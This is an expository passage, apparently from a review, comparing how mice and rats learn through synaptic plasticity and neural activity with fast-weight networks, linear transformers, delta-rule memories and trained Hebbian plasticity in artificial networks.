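Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a network in which the model cortex learned by predicting observations, and only the model basal ganglia learned from reward prediction errors. This departs from the second premise, that dopamine also shapes the prefrontal network. The model cortex is closer to the predictive agent that had to infer which door hid the tiger.

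### Slow and fast learning in mice

Hattori and colleagues tested the division between plasticity and activity more directly. Mice with their heads held still chose between licking a left port and a right port. On every trial, each port could load with a drop of water, with a probability of 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. A loaded port stayed loaded until the mouse chose it. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials, so the mice had to keep adjusting their choices to recent rewards.

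The mice had already spent a few weeks on simpler tasks, where they learned to wait for a signal and that both ports could give water. Over the following sessions they became better at choosing the side with the higher chance. To describe how they chose, Hattori and colleagues fitted a regression to each session:

ln(P_L/P_R) = Σ_{i=1}^{5} (β_i·R_i + γ_i·C_i) + b

P_L and P_R are the probabilities of choosing left and right. R_i is 1 if the mouse received a reward on the left i trials ago, −1 if it received one on the right, and 0 if it received none. C_i is 1 if the mouse chose left i trials ago and −1 if it chose right, and b is a constant preference for one side. If β_1 were 0.7, a reward on the left would double the odds of choosing left on the next trial. The reward weights grew over the weeks and settled into a stable pattern.

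Hattori and colleagues trained five recurrent networks on the same task. Each had 100 recurrent units, half for choosing actions and half for estimating value, and none of the gates found in an LSTM. The networks received the last choice and its outcome for a single time step, then had to retain that information for several steps before choosing again. Their weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session. Hattori and colleagues say they chose this schedule because networks whose weights change after every trial learn to rely on those changes. (Mikulik, in the 2020 debate, expected a network to develop an inner procedure even if its weights changed after every trial.) Under this schedule, fast learning in the networks has to depend on activity, so only the mice can provide evidence about brains.

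The networks learned to use past rewards, as the mice did, but they also learned to alternate. When the two sides have reward chances of 0.6 and 0.1, eight straight choices of the better side leave the other with a 61% chance of holding a reward, which makes it the better choice. With chances of 0.525 and 0.175, this takes only three choices. The mice showed no sign of taking this into account, so their strategy differed somewhat from the networks'.

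### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

Light activated the CaMKII inhibitor for three seconds after every choice. The inhibitor prevents new long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, but does not change synapses that are already strong. In slices of orbitofrontal cortex, the prefrontal region studied, it stopped synapses from growing under stimulation that normally enlarges them. It did not change how the neurons fired.

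Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity throughout 30 training sessions in five mice, with five littermates as controls. The person training the mice did not know which group each mouse was in. The two groups performed about equally for the first five days, after which the controls performed better. The treated mice were slower to base their choices on past rewards and slower to settle on a stable way of doing so.

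Another five mice trained normally until their use of past rewards had been stable for a week. The researchers then activated the inhibitor on alternate days, for ten sessions with it and ten without, and found no difference in performance or in the influence of past rewards.

To silence activity, the researchers used a light-sensitive protein to excite local inhibitory neurons, which suppressed the rest of the region. They did this in six trained mice on about 13% of trials, from half a second into the pause after an outcome until the signal for the next choice. On those trials, the mice's choices mostly stopped depending on past rewards. The light did not have this effect in five control mice without the protein.

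| Intervention | Mice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity block during 30 training sessions | 5 treated, 5 controls | Slower improvement across sessions |
| Plasticity block after training | 5, each compared with itself | No detectable change |
| Silencing on about 13% of trials after training | 6 treated, 5 controls | Past rewards lost most of their influence |

The plasticity block might have slowed training by impairing the region's normal function, but then trained mice should have done worse under it too, and they didn't. Their unchanged performance could also mean that the inhibitor didn't work or that the task doesn't depend on the region. But the slower training suggests that the inhibitor worked, and the silencing experiment suggests that the task does depend on the region. The simplest interpretation is that the region needs plasticity to learn a good way of using rewards, and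 activity to apply it from trial to trial.

The regression predicted the silenced mice's choices as well as before, so they weren't choosing at random, but the constant preference b now influenced them much more. Silencing one side of the brain had a similar effect in four mice. The preferred direction didn't depend on which side was silenced, and it drifted over days. Silencing therefore seems to have removed the influence of past rewards without pushing the mice towards a particular port, and left them with a habit stored elsewhere.

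Hattori and colleagues also followed the activity of the same neurons over weeks in seven mice. With training, the value of the last chosen side and the total value of both sides became easier to read from the neurons, and their representation became more stable. Both changes also occurred in the networks. The difference in value between left and right, which should matter most for the choice, became clearer in the networks but not detectably so in the mice. The strength of this signal in the mice was also unrelated to how much they relied on past rewards. The researchers suggest that the signal did not limit the mice's use of rewards.

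### How far the mouse experiments go

The block only slowed the mice's improvement across sessions, whereas freezing a network's weights would have stopped it. The inhibitor may have left some potentiation intact, orbitofrontal cortex may have used other forms of plasticity, or part of the learning may have happened in other regions. Plasticity in orbitofrontal cortex evidently helps with slow learning, but the experiment doesn't show that slow learning happens only there.

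The statistics for this comparison may also overstate the evidence from the ten mice. According to the methods section, the statistical model accounted for differences between days but not between mice, which would mean it treated repeated sessions from one mouse as independent. However, a figure legend describes the model differently.

The unchanged performance of trained mice is a null result from five animals. Comparing each mouse with itself over 20 sessions makes the test more sensitive than a comparison between two small groups, but it could still have missed a modest effect. Hattori and colleagues suggest that the plasticity the block missed could include short-term changes in neurotransmitter release.

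One of their checks is also puzzling. To make sure that weeks of light had not harmed the neurons, they recorded from one mouse with the inhibitor and one without after 30 sessions. The neurons represented value equally well in both, which suggests the light had not harmed them. But if plasticity in this region builds up its representation of value, one might expect 30 sessions of blocking plasticity to have weakened that representation. With only one mouse in each condition, the result is weak evidence either way.

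The task also limits what the experiments can show about learning to learn. Every session used the same two ports and the same four sets of reward probabilities, which changed in a fixed order. A trained mouse mainly needed to find out which side was currently better. In the terms of the 2020 debate, this is closer to task location than to task learning. The experiments separate fast learning from slow learning, but they don't test how well fast learning works on an unfamiliar problem. They also don't manipulate dopamine, so they don't test the premise that it drives slow learning.

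Other studies give a mixed picture of what orbitofrontal cortex does. *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* reports that suppressing orbitofrontal cortex with a drug-activated receptor in 11 mice had no significant effect on their estimated learning rate or on how many trials they needed to adjust to a reversal. The mice had to move around during the task, and the drug acted over a whole session, which might have given other regions time to compensate. Hattori and colleagues silenced orbitofrontal cortex for only a few seconds at a time, on trials the mice could not predict. Even with these differences in method, the contrasting results make it unlikely that fast learning always requires this region.

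Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced part of the same region while mice chose between different juices in varying amounts. The mice's preferences changed erratically and their choices became more variable. An animal can make such choices by comparing the juices on offer, without remembering the outcomes of the last few trials. Silencing can therefore impair the use of values even when a task requires little memory of recent rewards, so Hattori and colleagues' mice may have kept the memory but been unable to use it.

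*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) suggests another interpretation. If its conclusion also holds in mice, silencing might mainly prevent the animal from learning from the latest outcome. But this would not explain why earlier rewards lost their influence too. It also would not explain why that influence largely returned on the following trials, because a mouse that had failed to learn from an outcome would still lack that information later.

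### Rats that learn a depletion rule

The experiment by Sun and colleagues required a larger change of strategy. Four rats foraged in a maze with three Y-shaped patches, each with two feeding ports. Each port had a base reward probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For the first week or two, rewards depended only on these probabilities, which changed from time to time. The researchers then added a rule that as long as a rat went back and forth between the ports in one patch, their reward probabilities fell with each visit. The probabilities recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

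Sun and colleagues describe the fall in probability as a discount of 80%. But the depletion factor in their behavioural model has a true value of 0.8, where 1 means no depletion, so the probability apparently dropped to 80% of its previous level each time. A port that started at 0.8 would then go to 0.64 and 0.51.

On the first day under the new rule, the rats' choices implied a factor close to 1. They stayed in a patch until the rewards stopped coming, as an animal would if it relied on recent outcomes. By days five to seven, the factor was close to 0.8, and the rats had found a better strategy. They left the best patch for a short visit to a poorer one, then returned once the best patch had refilled. They often returned even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them, although an animal following a simple running average of rewards would have stayed.

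The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex. In each rat, the activity of 30% to 90% of the neurons varied with the value of leaving the current patch. On average, single neurons encoded this value and the rat's position in the task about as strongly late in learning as at the start, but the way the whole group's activity developed over time changed.

Sun and colleagues trained decoders to read the value of leaving from the group's activity. Late in learning, this value fell sharply when a rat entered a new patch, before the rat found out whether there was food, so the activity already reflected that the patch had refilled. The drop grew with learning in three of the four rats. On the first day, a reward lowered the value of leaving, but later the value rose after a rewarded visit, as it should if each visit depletes the patch.

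The results fit the idea that slow learning changes the rule by which fast learning updates values, but they can't show where the brain stores the new rule. Suppose a researcher records the activation h of the running-average unit and finds that h now moves half the way towards each payout instead of a tenth. The weight a might have changed from 0.1 to 0.5. But the rate could also be the activity of another unit, like the one that counted payouts, and a change in that activity would make h move in the same way. In the equation for a recurrent network, a change in the weights, the inputs or the starting state can produce a new pattern of states.

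The change lasted from one day to the next, and activity alone probably would not preserve a rule overnight. So some connections in the rats' brains had most likely changed, though not necessarily in the recorded region. Sun and colleagues say they did not directly probe synaptic mechanisms. Repeating their recordings while blocking plasticity in the prefrontal cortex would show whether the new pattern can develop without synaptic changes there.

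Recordings can fail to show even which calculation the brain performs. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Integration of Time and Reward Explains Value-Sensitive Foraging Decisions*, studied mice deciding when to leave a virtual patch. Several models in which time and rewards pushed the decision in opposite directions could explain the behaviour, and the researchers could read each model's decision variables equally well from activity in the frontal cortex.

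### Values in activity or in synapses

Persistent activity that tracks an option's value can arise whether the value is stored in the activity itself or in synapses. Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, built one model of each kind for a task much like Hattori and colleagues'. In the first, the neural integrator, a group of neurons can hold any of a continuous range of activity levels. A prediction error moves the activity up or down, and it stays at the new level until the next error. In the second, the prediction error changes the connections between neurons that have just been active together. Stronger connections then keep those neurons more active during the pause before the next trial.

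Both models use nearly the same arithmetic as the running average, but one holds the estimate as an activation and the other as a connection strength. Both reproduced the persistent activity that other researchers had recorded in mice and accounted for a mouse's choices about as well as standard behavioural models. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc*, from another group, describes two models of reversal learning, one based on synaptic plasticity and one on slow neural dynamics. Each reproduced both the behaviour and the recordings, so these results did not distinguish the two mechanisms either.

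The models of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues do respond differently to interference:

| Test | Value held in activity | Value held in synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly disturb the neurons between trials | The value can shift and stay shifted | Activity returns to its earlier level |
| Slightly disturb the connections | The value drifts | The average value holds steady |
| Observe the response to random input | Its timescale does not depend on value | It is slower when value is higher |

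In the integrator, pushes in random directions had to be about three to five times stronger than pushes along the direction that encodes value to have a comparable effect. A strong push applied equally to all the neurons, which is closer to what light does in an animal, could also disrupt the stored value.

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues favour the synaptic model because it is more robust than the integrator. They add that the timescale of activity in monkeys does vary with value, and that the integrator needs a separate error signal for each option, for which evidence from dopamine neurons is lacking. But the integrator's fragility may partly reflect their particular design, which, like the hand-built networks of 1999, needs very precise connections to hold a value. They acknowledge that a chain of separate stable states, or stronger nonlinearities, might make it more robust. Training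 can also produce stable activity. Li and colleagues' maze agents, for example, returned to their loops after a disturbance.

In Hattori and colleagues' mice, the silencing lasted 6.5 to 9 seconds, long enough to erase a value that existed only in the region's activity. Yet the influence of past rewards largely returned on the following trials, as the synaptic model predicts. That model also predicts that blocking plasticity should stop trained mice from updating their values, but they kept updating them. So neither model works for this region if the synaptic changes depend on CaMKII.

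Perhaps another region stores the values and orbitofrontal cortex uses them. Hattori and colleagues expect other regions to help maintain and update values. The memory there could consist of activity, synaptic changes or both, and their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Separate storage would weaken the comparison with a recurrent network, where the same units hold the memory and use it. Activity in orbitofrontal cortex would still be important for fast learning, because the mice could hardly use their past rewards without it.

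Another possibility is short-term synaptic plasticity. When a neuron fires repeatedly, its synapses can become stronger or weaker, usually for no more than seconds, before returning to normal. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) uses a simulation to show how this could help a network remember. The network's long-term recurrent weights were fixed, but recent activity temporarily scaled them up or down, in a different pattern for each goal it had to remember. Networks with this feature succeeded more often at planning a series of actions, with or without added noise. The evidence that it protected them against noise was weaker. After the researchers tuned the overall strength of the recurrent connections separately for networks with and without the feature, noise reduced both versions' success rates by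 similar amounts (a difference of 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to 6.3).

Temporary changes of this kind could survive both of Hattori and colleagues' interventions. The CaMKII block would leave them intact, and they could outlast a short silence, so the memory would be available again once the neurons resumed firing. But the changes would have to last up to nine seconds without activity to renew them, and the mice's choices depended on rewards from several trials back, with trials at least seven seconds apart. Storage in another region seems the simpler explanation for the mice. To test whether temporary changes hold the memory, researchers would need to disrupt them in trained animals while leaving the neurons able to fire, and see whether past rewards still influenced the next choice.

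## When the state is itself a set of weights: fast-weight networks

Fast weights are the artificial counterpart of the short-lived synaptic changes that might hold the mice's memory. A fast weight multiplies a signal like any other weight, but it changes at every step while the network runs, as an activation does. The network's ordinary weights, called slow weights, control these changes and stay fixed after training.

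*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews the history of this idea. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts suggested replacing alterable connections with recurrent loops, much as Cotter and Conwell later did in their theorem. In the 1980s, several researchers built networks with both fast and slow weights, but none of these networks learned how to change its fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber added this in the early 1990s, with a slow network that learned by gradient descent to compute weight changes for a fast one. Part of his aim was to have more changing values per trained weight than standard recurrent networks have. In 2016, Jimmy Ba and colleagues added fast weights to a recurrent network so that it would favour patterns it had met recently. All the network's connections were equally plastic, and training adjusted only the slow weights.

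### Writing to a matrix and reading from it

In the simplest version, the slow weights turn each input into three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast weights form a matrix S, which starts at zero. The additive rule is

S ← S + v·kᵀ,

where v·kᵀ is the matrix of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. The output is S·q. The slow network only has to produce two short lists to change the whole matrix. If S has 100 rows and 100 columns, that means 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

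Suppose the network stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0). S becomes (3, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the network then stores 5 under the same key, the additive rule adds 5 to the 3 instead of replacing it, so S becomes (8, 0) and the query returns 8.

The delta rule looks up the old value first:

S ← S + η(v − S·k)·kᵀ

S·k is what the memory currently returns for the key, and η is a learning rate. With η = 1, the first write again gives (3, 0). At the second write, the error is 5 − 3 = 2, so S changes to (5, 0) and the query returns 5. With η = 0.5, the query returns 1.5 after the first write and 3.25 after the second, the same values as the running average with a = 0.5.

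This is also the error-correction rule from the 1990 construction, with k as the input and v as the correct answer. In that example, the same number could be either a connection strength or an activation, and in a fast-weight network it is both.

Overlapping keys interfere with one another. When S is (5, 0), the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 3, although the network has stored nothing under that key. Storing 7 there by the delta rule with η = 1 changes S to (7.4, 3.2). The new key then returns 7, but the old one returns 7.4 instead of 5. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that keys must be at right angles to avoid this, and that keys of d numbers allow only d such directions. The delta rule lets a network replace associations it no longer needs, but it doesn't raise this limit. In their version, the slow weights also set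 η at each step.

### Attention without the softmax

A transformer's attention layer keeps a list of all past keys and values. It compares the query with every key, uses softmax to turn the results into shares that add up to 1, and returns the average of the values weighted by those shares. If the only stored values are 3 and 5, both under the same key, each gets a share of one half and the layer returns 4.

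Without the softmax, the output is

v_1(k_1·q) + v_2(k_2·q) + … = (v_1·k_1ᵀ + v_2·k_2ᵀ + …)·q = S·q.

In the example this is 3 + 5 = 8, as under the additive rule. A growing list of activations and a fixed-size matrix of fast weights therefore compute the same function. Schlag and colleagues used this equivalence to show that linear transformers, which replace the softmax with a simpler function, are fast-weight networks apart from a normalising term.

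Linear transformers need the same amount of computation at every step, however long the input, but Irie and Gershman report that in practice they perform well below ordinary transformers. The softmax lets a network focus sharply on one entry in a long list. Without it, even a list that keeps growing is no more powerful than the matrix.

### Update rules in recent language models

Many recent recurrent architectures for language differ mainly in how they update S. Suppose the memory holds 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and the network now stores 5 under (1, 0). The table shows what each key then returns for example values of η and the decay factor λ.

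| Architecture | Update | Key (1, 0) | Key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer, unnormalised | S + v·kᵀ | 8 | 7 |
| RetNet, λ = 0.9 | λS + v·kᵀ | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Mamba2, if the input sets λ to 0 | λS + v·kᵀ | 5 | 0 |
| DeltaNet, η = 1 | S + η(v − S·k)·kᵀ | 5 | 7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, λ = 0.9, η = 1 | λS + η(v − λS·k)·kᵀ | 5 | 6.3 |

RetNet always forgets at the same rate. Mamba2's rate can vary with the input, which is useful when an input marks the start of a new task, but it can't clear one key without also clearing the other, as DeltaNet can. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently done better than the additive rule in language modelling, video games and other tasks. Gated DeltaNet has done better still on language, but they found that its decay hurt performance in some games, so the best way to forget seems to depend on the task.

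*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design with 150 million parameters on visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate an unfamiliar rule, which the system must apply to a new grid. The demonstrations update a recurrent memory while the parameters stay fixed. With two attempts per puzzle, the system solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a standard test of this kind.

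In a more direct test of the memory, the demonstrations replaced each colour with another according to a newly made list. The system applied the list correctly in all 96 test cases, with between two and eight colours to remember. It extended some rules better than others. It continued lines to the edge of the grid and copied shapes correctly in all 48 cases of each, including longer distances and more copies than the demonstrations had shown. After demonstrations of sorting up to four bars, it failed to sort eight in all 24 cases, but with one eight-bar demonstration it succeeded in 13. Pathway, the company behind the system, keeps the exact update rule secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles those in the table.

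### Training a small model inside the state

The delta rule is itself a step of gradient descent. Take the loss

L(S) = ½‖v − S·k‖²,

half the sum of squared errors when the memory tries to return v for the key k. Its gradient with respect to S is −(v − S·k)·kᵀ, so a step of size η against the gradient gives the delta rule exactly. Irie and Gershman show that the other rules in the table also correspond to gradient steps, each on its own loss. A decay factor, for example, corresponds to a penalty on large entries in S.

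Test-time training extends this idea by replacing the matrix with a small model f_S, whose own weights S are the state:

S ← S − η·∇_S ½‖v − f_S(k)‖²

If f_S is linear, this is the delta rule again. If it has a hidden layer, the memory can store more complicated relations between keys and values, but this requires running backpropagation through the small model while the large one is in use. Other designs, such as MesaNet, specify a loss and use an explicit optimiser to find the S that minimises it. If that loss were the total squared error over everything stored so far, the key in the first example would return 4, the average of 3 and 5.

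Some researchers also use the term "test-time training" for methods that adjust a model's slow weights during use. The difference matters for safety tests and frozen-weight experiments because changes to the slow weights can persist after the task unless someone restores the original weights.

Irie and Gershman connect these networks with mesa-optimisation because the trained system contains a second optimiser with its own objective. The designers built in this optimiser, so its presence isn't evidence that training tends to produce one. It also optimises what the memory returns for a key, which is very different from comparing plans of action.

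### Gradient descent in context: constructions and trained networks

A gradient step on the memory's own loss is also a gradient step on the task only if the slow weights supply suitable keys and values. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed such weights by hand for linear regression with the additive rule.

In their construction, which Irie and Gershman reproduce, each input contains an example x and its correct answer y. The slow weights use x as the key and the error of a fixed starting model as the value. If the starting model always predicts 0, the error is y. For a function that doubles its input, the examples (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4) add 2 and 8 to the memory, which then holds 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, this gives a weight of 2, and the network correctly predicts 6 for x = 3. With a rate of 0.1, it would predict 3.

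This is equivalent to a single gradient step on both examples together, because the network computes both errors using the starting model. The delta rule would compute the second error after updating on the first example. The best learning rate also depends on the inputs, so a network whose slow weights fix one rate can suit only typical examples.

The construction shows what a network could do, but evidence about what trained networks do comes mostly from small models and linear regression. Zucchet and colleagues' simplified gated network learned virtually the same function as the best single gradient step, and Jiang and colleagues proved that training makes a simplified Mamba layer implement a variant of gradient descent. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings for simplified transformer blocks trained on regression.

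Other trained networks learn in other ways. Mamba learned to count transitions when trained to predict Markov chains, and ordinary GRUs did better at regression than one step of gradient descent can. Training therefore seems to produce whatever procedure suits the task and the architecture, which is sometimes gradient descent.

Large language models are harder to judge. Irie and Gershman argue that these models' ability to learn in context is unsurprising, because predicting text word by word gives a model the constant feedback on its predictions that meta-learning requires. That could explain why the models learn in context, but not what method they use.

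### Rewriting the context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues showed that, for a transformer, one can exactly rewrite the effect of context as a change of weights. A transformer block has an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a query x alone, A(C, x) its output when the context C comes first, and W the first weight matrix of the network that follows. If A(x) isn't zero, the block gives the same output without the context when

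ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

is added to W. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W·(A(C, x) − A(x)), exactly the part that was missing. Of all the changes that would do this, ΔW is the smallest, and it has the same form as v·kᵀ, one list multiplied by another.

For example, let W = (4, 3), A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2). The next layer receives 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10 with the context and 4 without it. The formula gives ΔW = (6, 0), so the new weights are (10, 3), which produce 10 without the context.

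A second query in the same context has A(x) = (1, 1) and A(C, x) = (2, 1). With the context, the next layer should receive 11, but the weights (10, 3) give 13, so this query needs its own change, (2, 2). In general, no single new set of weights can replace the context for every query. With linear attention, part of the change is the same for all queries. That part is the fast-weight matrix S, the sum of v·kᵀ over the context.

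The transformer never calculates any of these changes, so Dherin and colleagues call them implicit. They describe their result as an equivalence with a computation that the transformer doesn't perform. This equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that a network has learned to learn.

Dherin and colleagues also write the implicit change from each added word of context as a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitable series of losses. It is more informative to show that those losses relate to the task. They prove this for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the result is one gradient step on the squared error. In their experiments on linear functions, the implicit changes followed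 a course similar to ordinary fine-tuning, even with softmax attention.

### Why the difference is more than a matter of description

If we can rewrite context as weights, and attention as a fast-weight matrix, the difference between "weights" and "activations" may be only a matter of wording. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies the same algebra in reverse. It rewrites the output of a linear layer trained in the ordinary way as attention to the layer's training examples, and uses this to trace which examples influenced a prediction.

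The error-correcting unit from 1990 illustrates this. It reached a weight of 2.0 through changes of 0.5 × 1 and 0.75 × 2, where each first number is the learning rate times the error and each second number is the input. For a new input of 3, one can calculate the output from the two examples without using the final weight:

0.5 × (1 × 3) + 0.75 × (2 × 3) = 6

By this standard, even ordinary training could count as storing examples for later attention. But two descriptions can agree on every output and still differ about what would happen if someone interfered with the system. If an experimenter freezes the matrix W in a transformer, the model still uses its context as before, because the implicit change to W never took place. Freezing the matrix S in a fast-weight network stops it from storing anything new. Deleting the context from the transformer's memory removes the context's effect, whereas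 deleting the training data does nothing to a layer that has already been trained.

In a fast-weight network, Wang and colleagues' test with frozen weights therefore has to specify which weights are frozen. Freezing the slow weights leaves learning within the task intact, while freezing S stops it. Resetting S to zero erases what the network has learned about the current task, but not its ability to learn. Damaging the slow weights that produce keys and values would leave the current contents of S in place but spoil the next write. By these tests, S is state, although it multiplies signals like a weight. The learning rule is in the slow weights and the fixed form of the update.

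Removing a single memory is also harder with the delta rule. A transformer can drop one entry from its list, and a network using the additive rule can subtract the corresponding v·kᵀ from S. With the delta rule, later writes depend on earlier ones, so subtracting what one write added doesn't undo its effect on the writes that followed. When η was 0.5, storing 3 and then 5 gave 3.25, of which the first write had added 1.5. Subtracting that leaves 1.75, but a network that had never stored the 3 would return 2.5.

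These memories also differ in capacity. The 48-unit LSTM in Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments carried 96 numbers from step to step, while a fast-weight matrix with 48 rows and columns carries 2,304. An ordinary transformer's list of past inputs grows with the input until it fills the context window. That list has to stay available for as long as the model uses it, whereas a trained weight remains usable without the examples that shaped it.

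### Trained plasticity compared with ordinary activations

In the networks so far, the slow weights control what the network writes, but every connection in S follows the same rule. *Differentiable plasticity* also trained how plastic each connection is. The effective strength of the connection from unit i to unit j was

w_ij + α_ij·H_ij,

where w_ij is an ordinary weight and H_ij is a running average of the product of the two units' activity. This is a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The outer loop set w_ij, the plasticity α_ij and the speed of the running average. H_ij started at zero in every episode.

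One task was to memorise two random patterns of 50 bits and complete one of them from half its bits. A plastic network of 51 units brought its mean error below 0.01 within 2,000 training episodes. An LSTM with 2,050 units took about 500,000 episodes to solve the task imperfectly, and an ordinary recurrent network of the same size hardly improved. The plastic network's state held about 2,650 changing numbers, compared with about 4,100 in the LSTM, so its advantage didn't come simply from a larger state. Researchers already knew that Hebbian networks suit this kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of learning.

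In a maze task closer to meta-reinforcement learning, the maze stayed the same but the reward moved to a new place in each episode. Over 15 training runs per condition, networks with individually trained plasticity earned clearly more reward than networks without plasticity or with the same plasticity in every connection. The researchers describe the version without plasticity as conceptually identical to Wang and colleagues' method. But it used a simple recurrent network, whereas Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, which might have narrowed the gap.

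*Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compares a Hebbian rule with a gradient-based one, and includes LSTMs in the comparisons. (This Duan did not design RL².) Under the gradient-based rule, the network computes a loss from its own output, without the correct answer, and changes its plastic weights according to that loss's gradient. All the networks had about the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy at classifying images after one example of each of five classes, and error at learning functions from ten examples.

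| Network | Image accuracy | Error, linear functions | Error, small neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no plasticity | 49.9% | 0.605 | 0.241 |
| LSTM, Hebbian | 50.0% | 0.446 | 0.282 |
| LSTM, gradient-based | 50.5% | 0.300 | 0.142 |
| Simple network, no plasticity | 39.9% | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| Simple network, Hebbian | 55.5% | 0.378 | 0.165 |
| Simple network, gradient-based | 51.2% | 0.301 | 0.142 |

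Plasticity helped the simple network on every task. It made almost no difference to the LSTM on these images, and on one kind of function the LSTM did worse with the Hebbian rule than with no plasticity. Duan, Jia and colleagues suggest that plastic weights provide the stable storage that an LSTM already has in its memory cells. The gradient-based rule did best at learning functions, perhaps because it can coordinate changes across layers.

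The networks had matching parameter counts, but the plastic ones had far more room to store what they learned during a task, because every plastic connection adds a changing value to the state. Kirsch and colleagues found that state size could explain much of the difference between architectures in learning unfamiliar tasks. Some of the benefit in the table may therefore come from a larger memory, whatever form it takes.

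Transformers already have a large memory in the form of their context. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added the same two kinds of plasticity to small transformers, with mixed results:

| Task | No plasticity | Hebbian | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence, accuracy | 72.1% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Pairing cues with rewards, error | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
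| Classifying photographs, accuracy | 28.9% | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| Classifying handwritten characters, accuracy | 19.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Learning a function, error | 1.997 | 1.546 | 1.589 |

Only the last task shows a clear benefit. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. In the character classification task, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Training was also very short, with 100 sequences for copying and 750 functions for the last task. The plain transformer's error of 1.997 is more than three times the 0.605 that Chaudhary quotes for a plain recurrent network, which suggests that the transformer had barely learned the task. Plasticity may have helped the transformers learn sooner, but it might not help a fully trained one.

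In Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), *AutoHebb*, the network has no recurrent connections at all. It carries no activations from one trial to the next, so anything it remembers has to be in its plastic weights. After each answer, a small control network receives the main network's activity and a signal for right or wrong. It produces a number m, comparable to a dopamine signal, which scales a Hebbian update:

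P ← λP + η·m·h_out·h_inᵀ

P holds the plastic weights, and h_in and h_out are the activity on either side of them. Training sets all the other weights, and P starts each episode at zero.

One task presents eight random patterns with a hidden order. The network learns from neighbouring pairs (A before B, B before C) and then has to order two items it has never seen together, such as B and E. In a second task, it has to judge whether items belong to the same group. In a third, a network trained only on single lists learns two lists of four, sees the pair that joins them and then has to order items from different lists. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

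| Method | Ordering | Grouping | Joining lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two control signals | 98.6% | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| AutoHebb, one control signal | 90.4% | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| Best Hebbian network without a control signal | 87.8% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| MAML | 69.7% | 50.2% | 62.1% |

The control signal helped on all three tasks. The results tables include other methods that change weights, but no recurrent network that relies on activations alone, so they don't show whether plastic weights have an advantage over activations on these tasks.

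Levine and colleagues also worked out how simplified versions of the trained networks solve these tasks. For a single list, plastic weights at the output were enough. The network stored a rank for each item, chose between two items by subtracting their ranks, and corrected both ranks after a mistake. This method can't join two lists, because seeing D and E together changes only the ranks of D and E. For that, the network needed a second set of plastic weights, which stored the items that had appeared together. Seeing D then also recalled its neighbours, so one correction could shift the ranks of the whole list.
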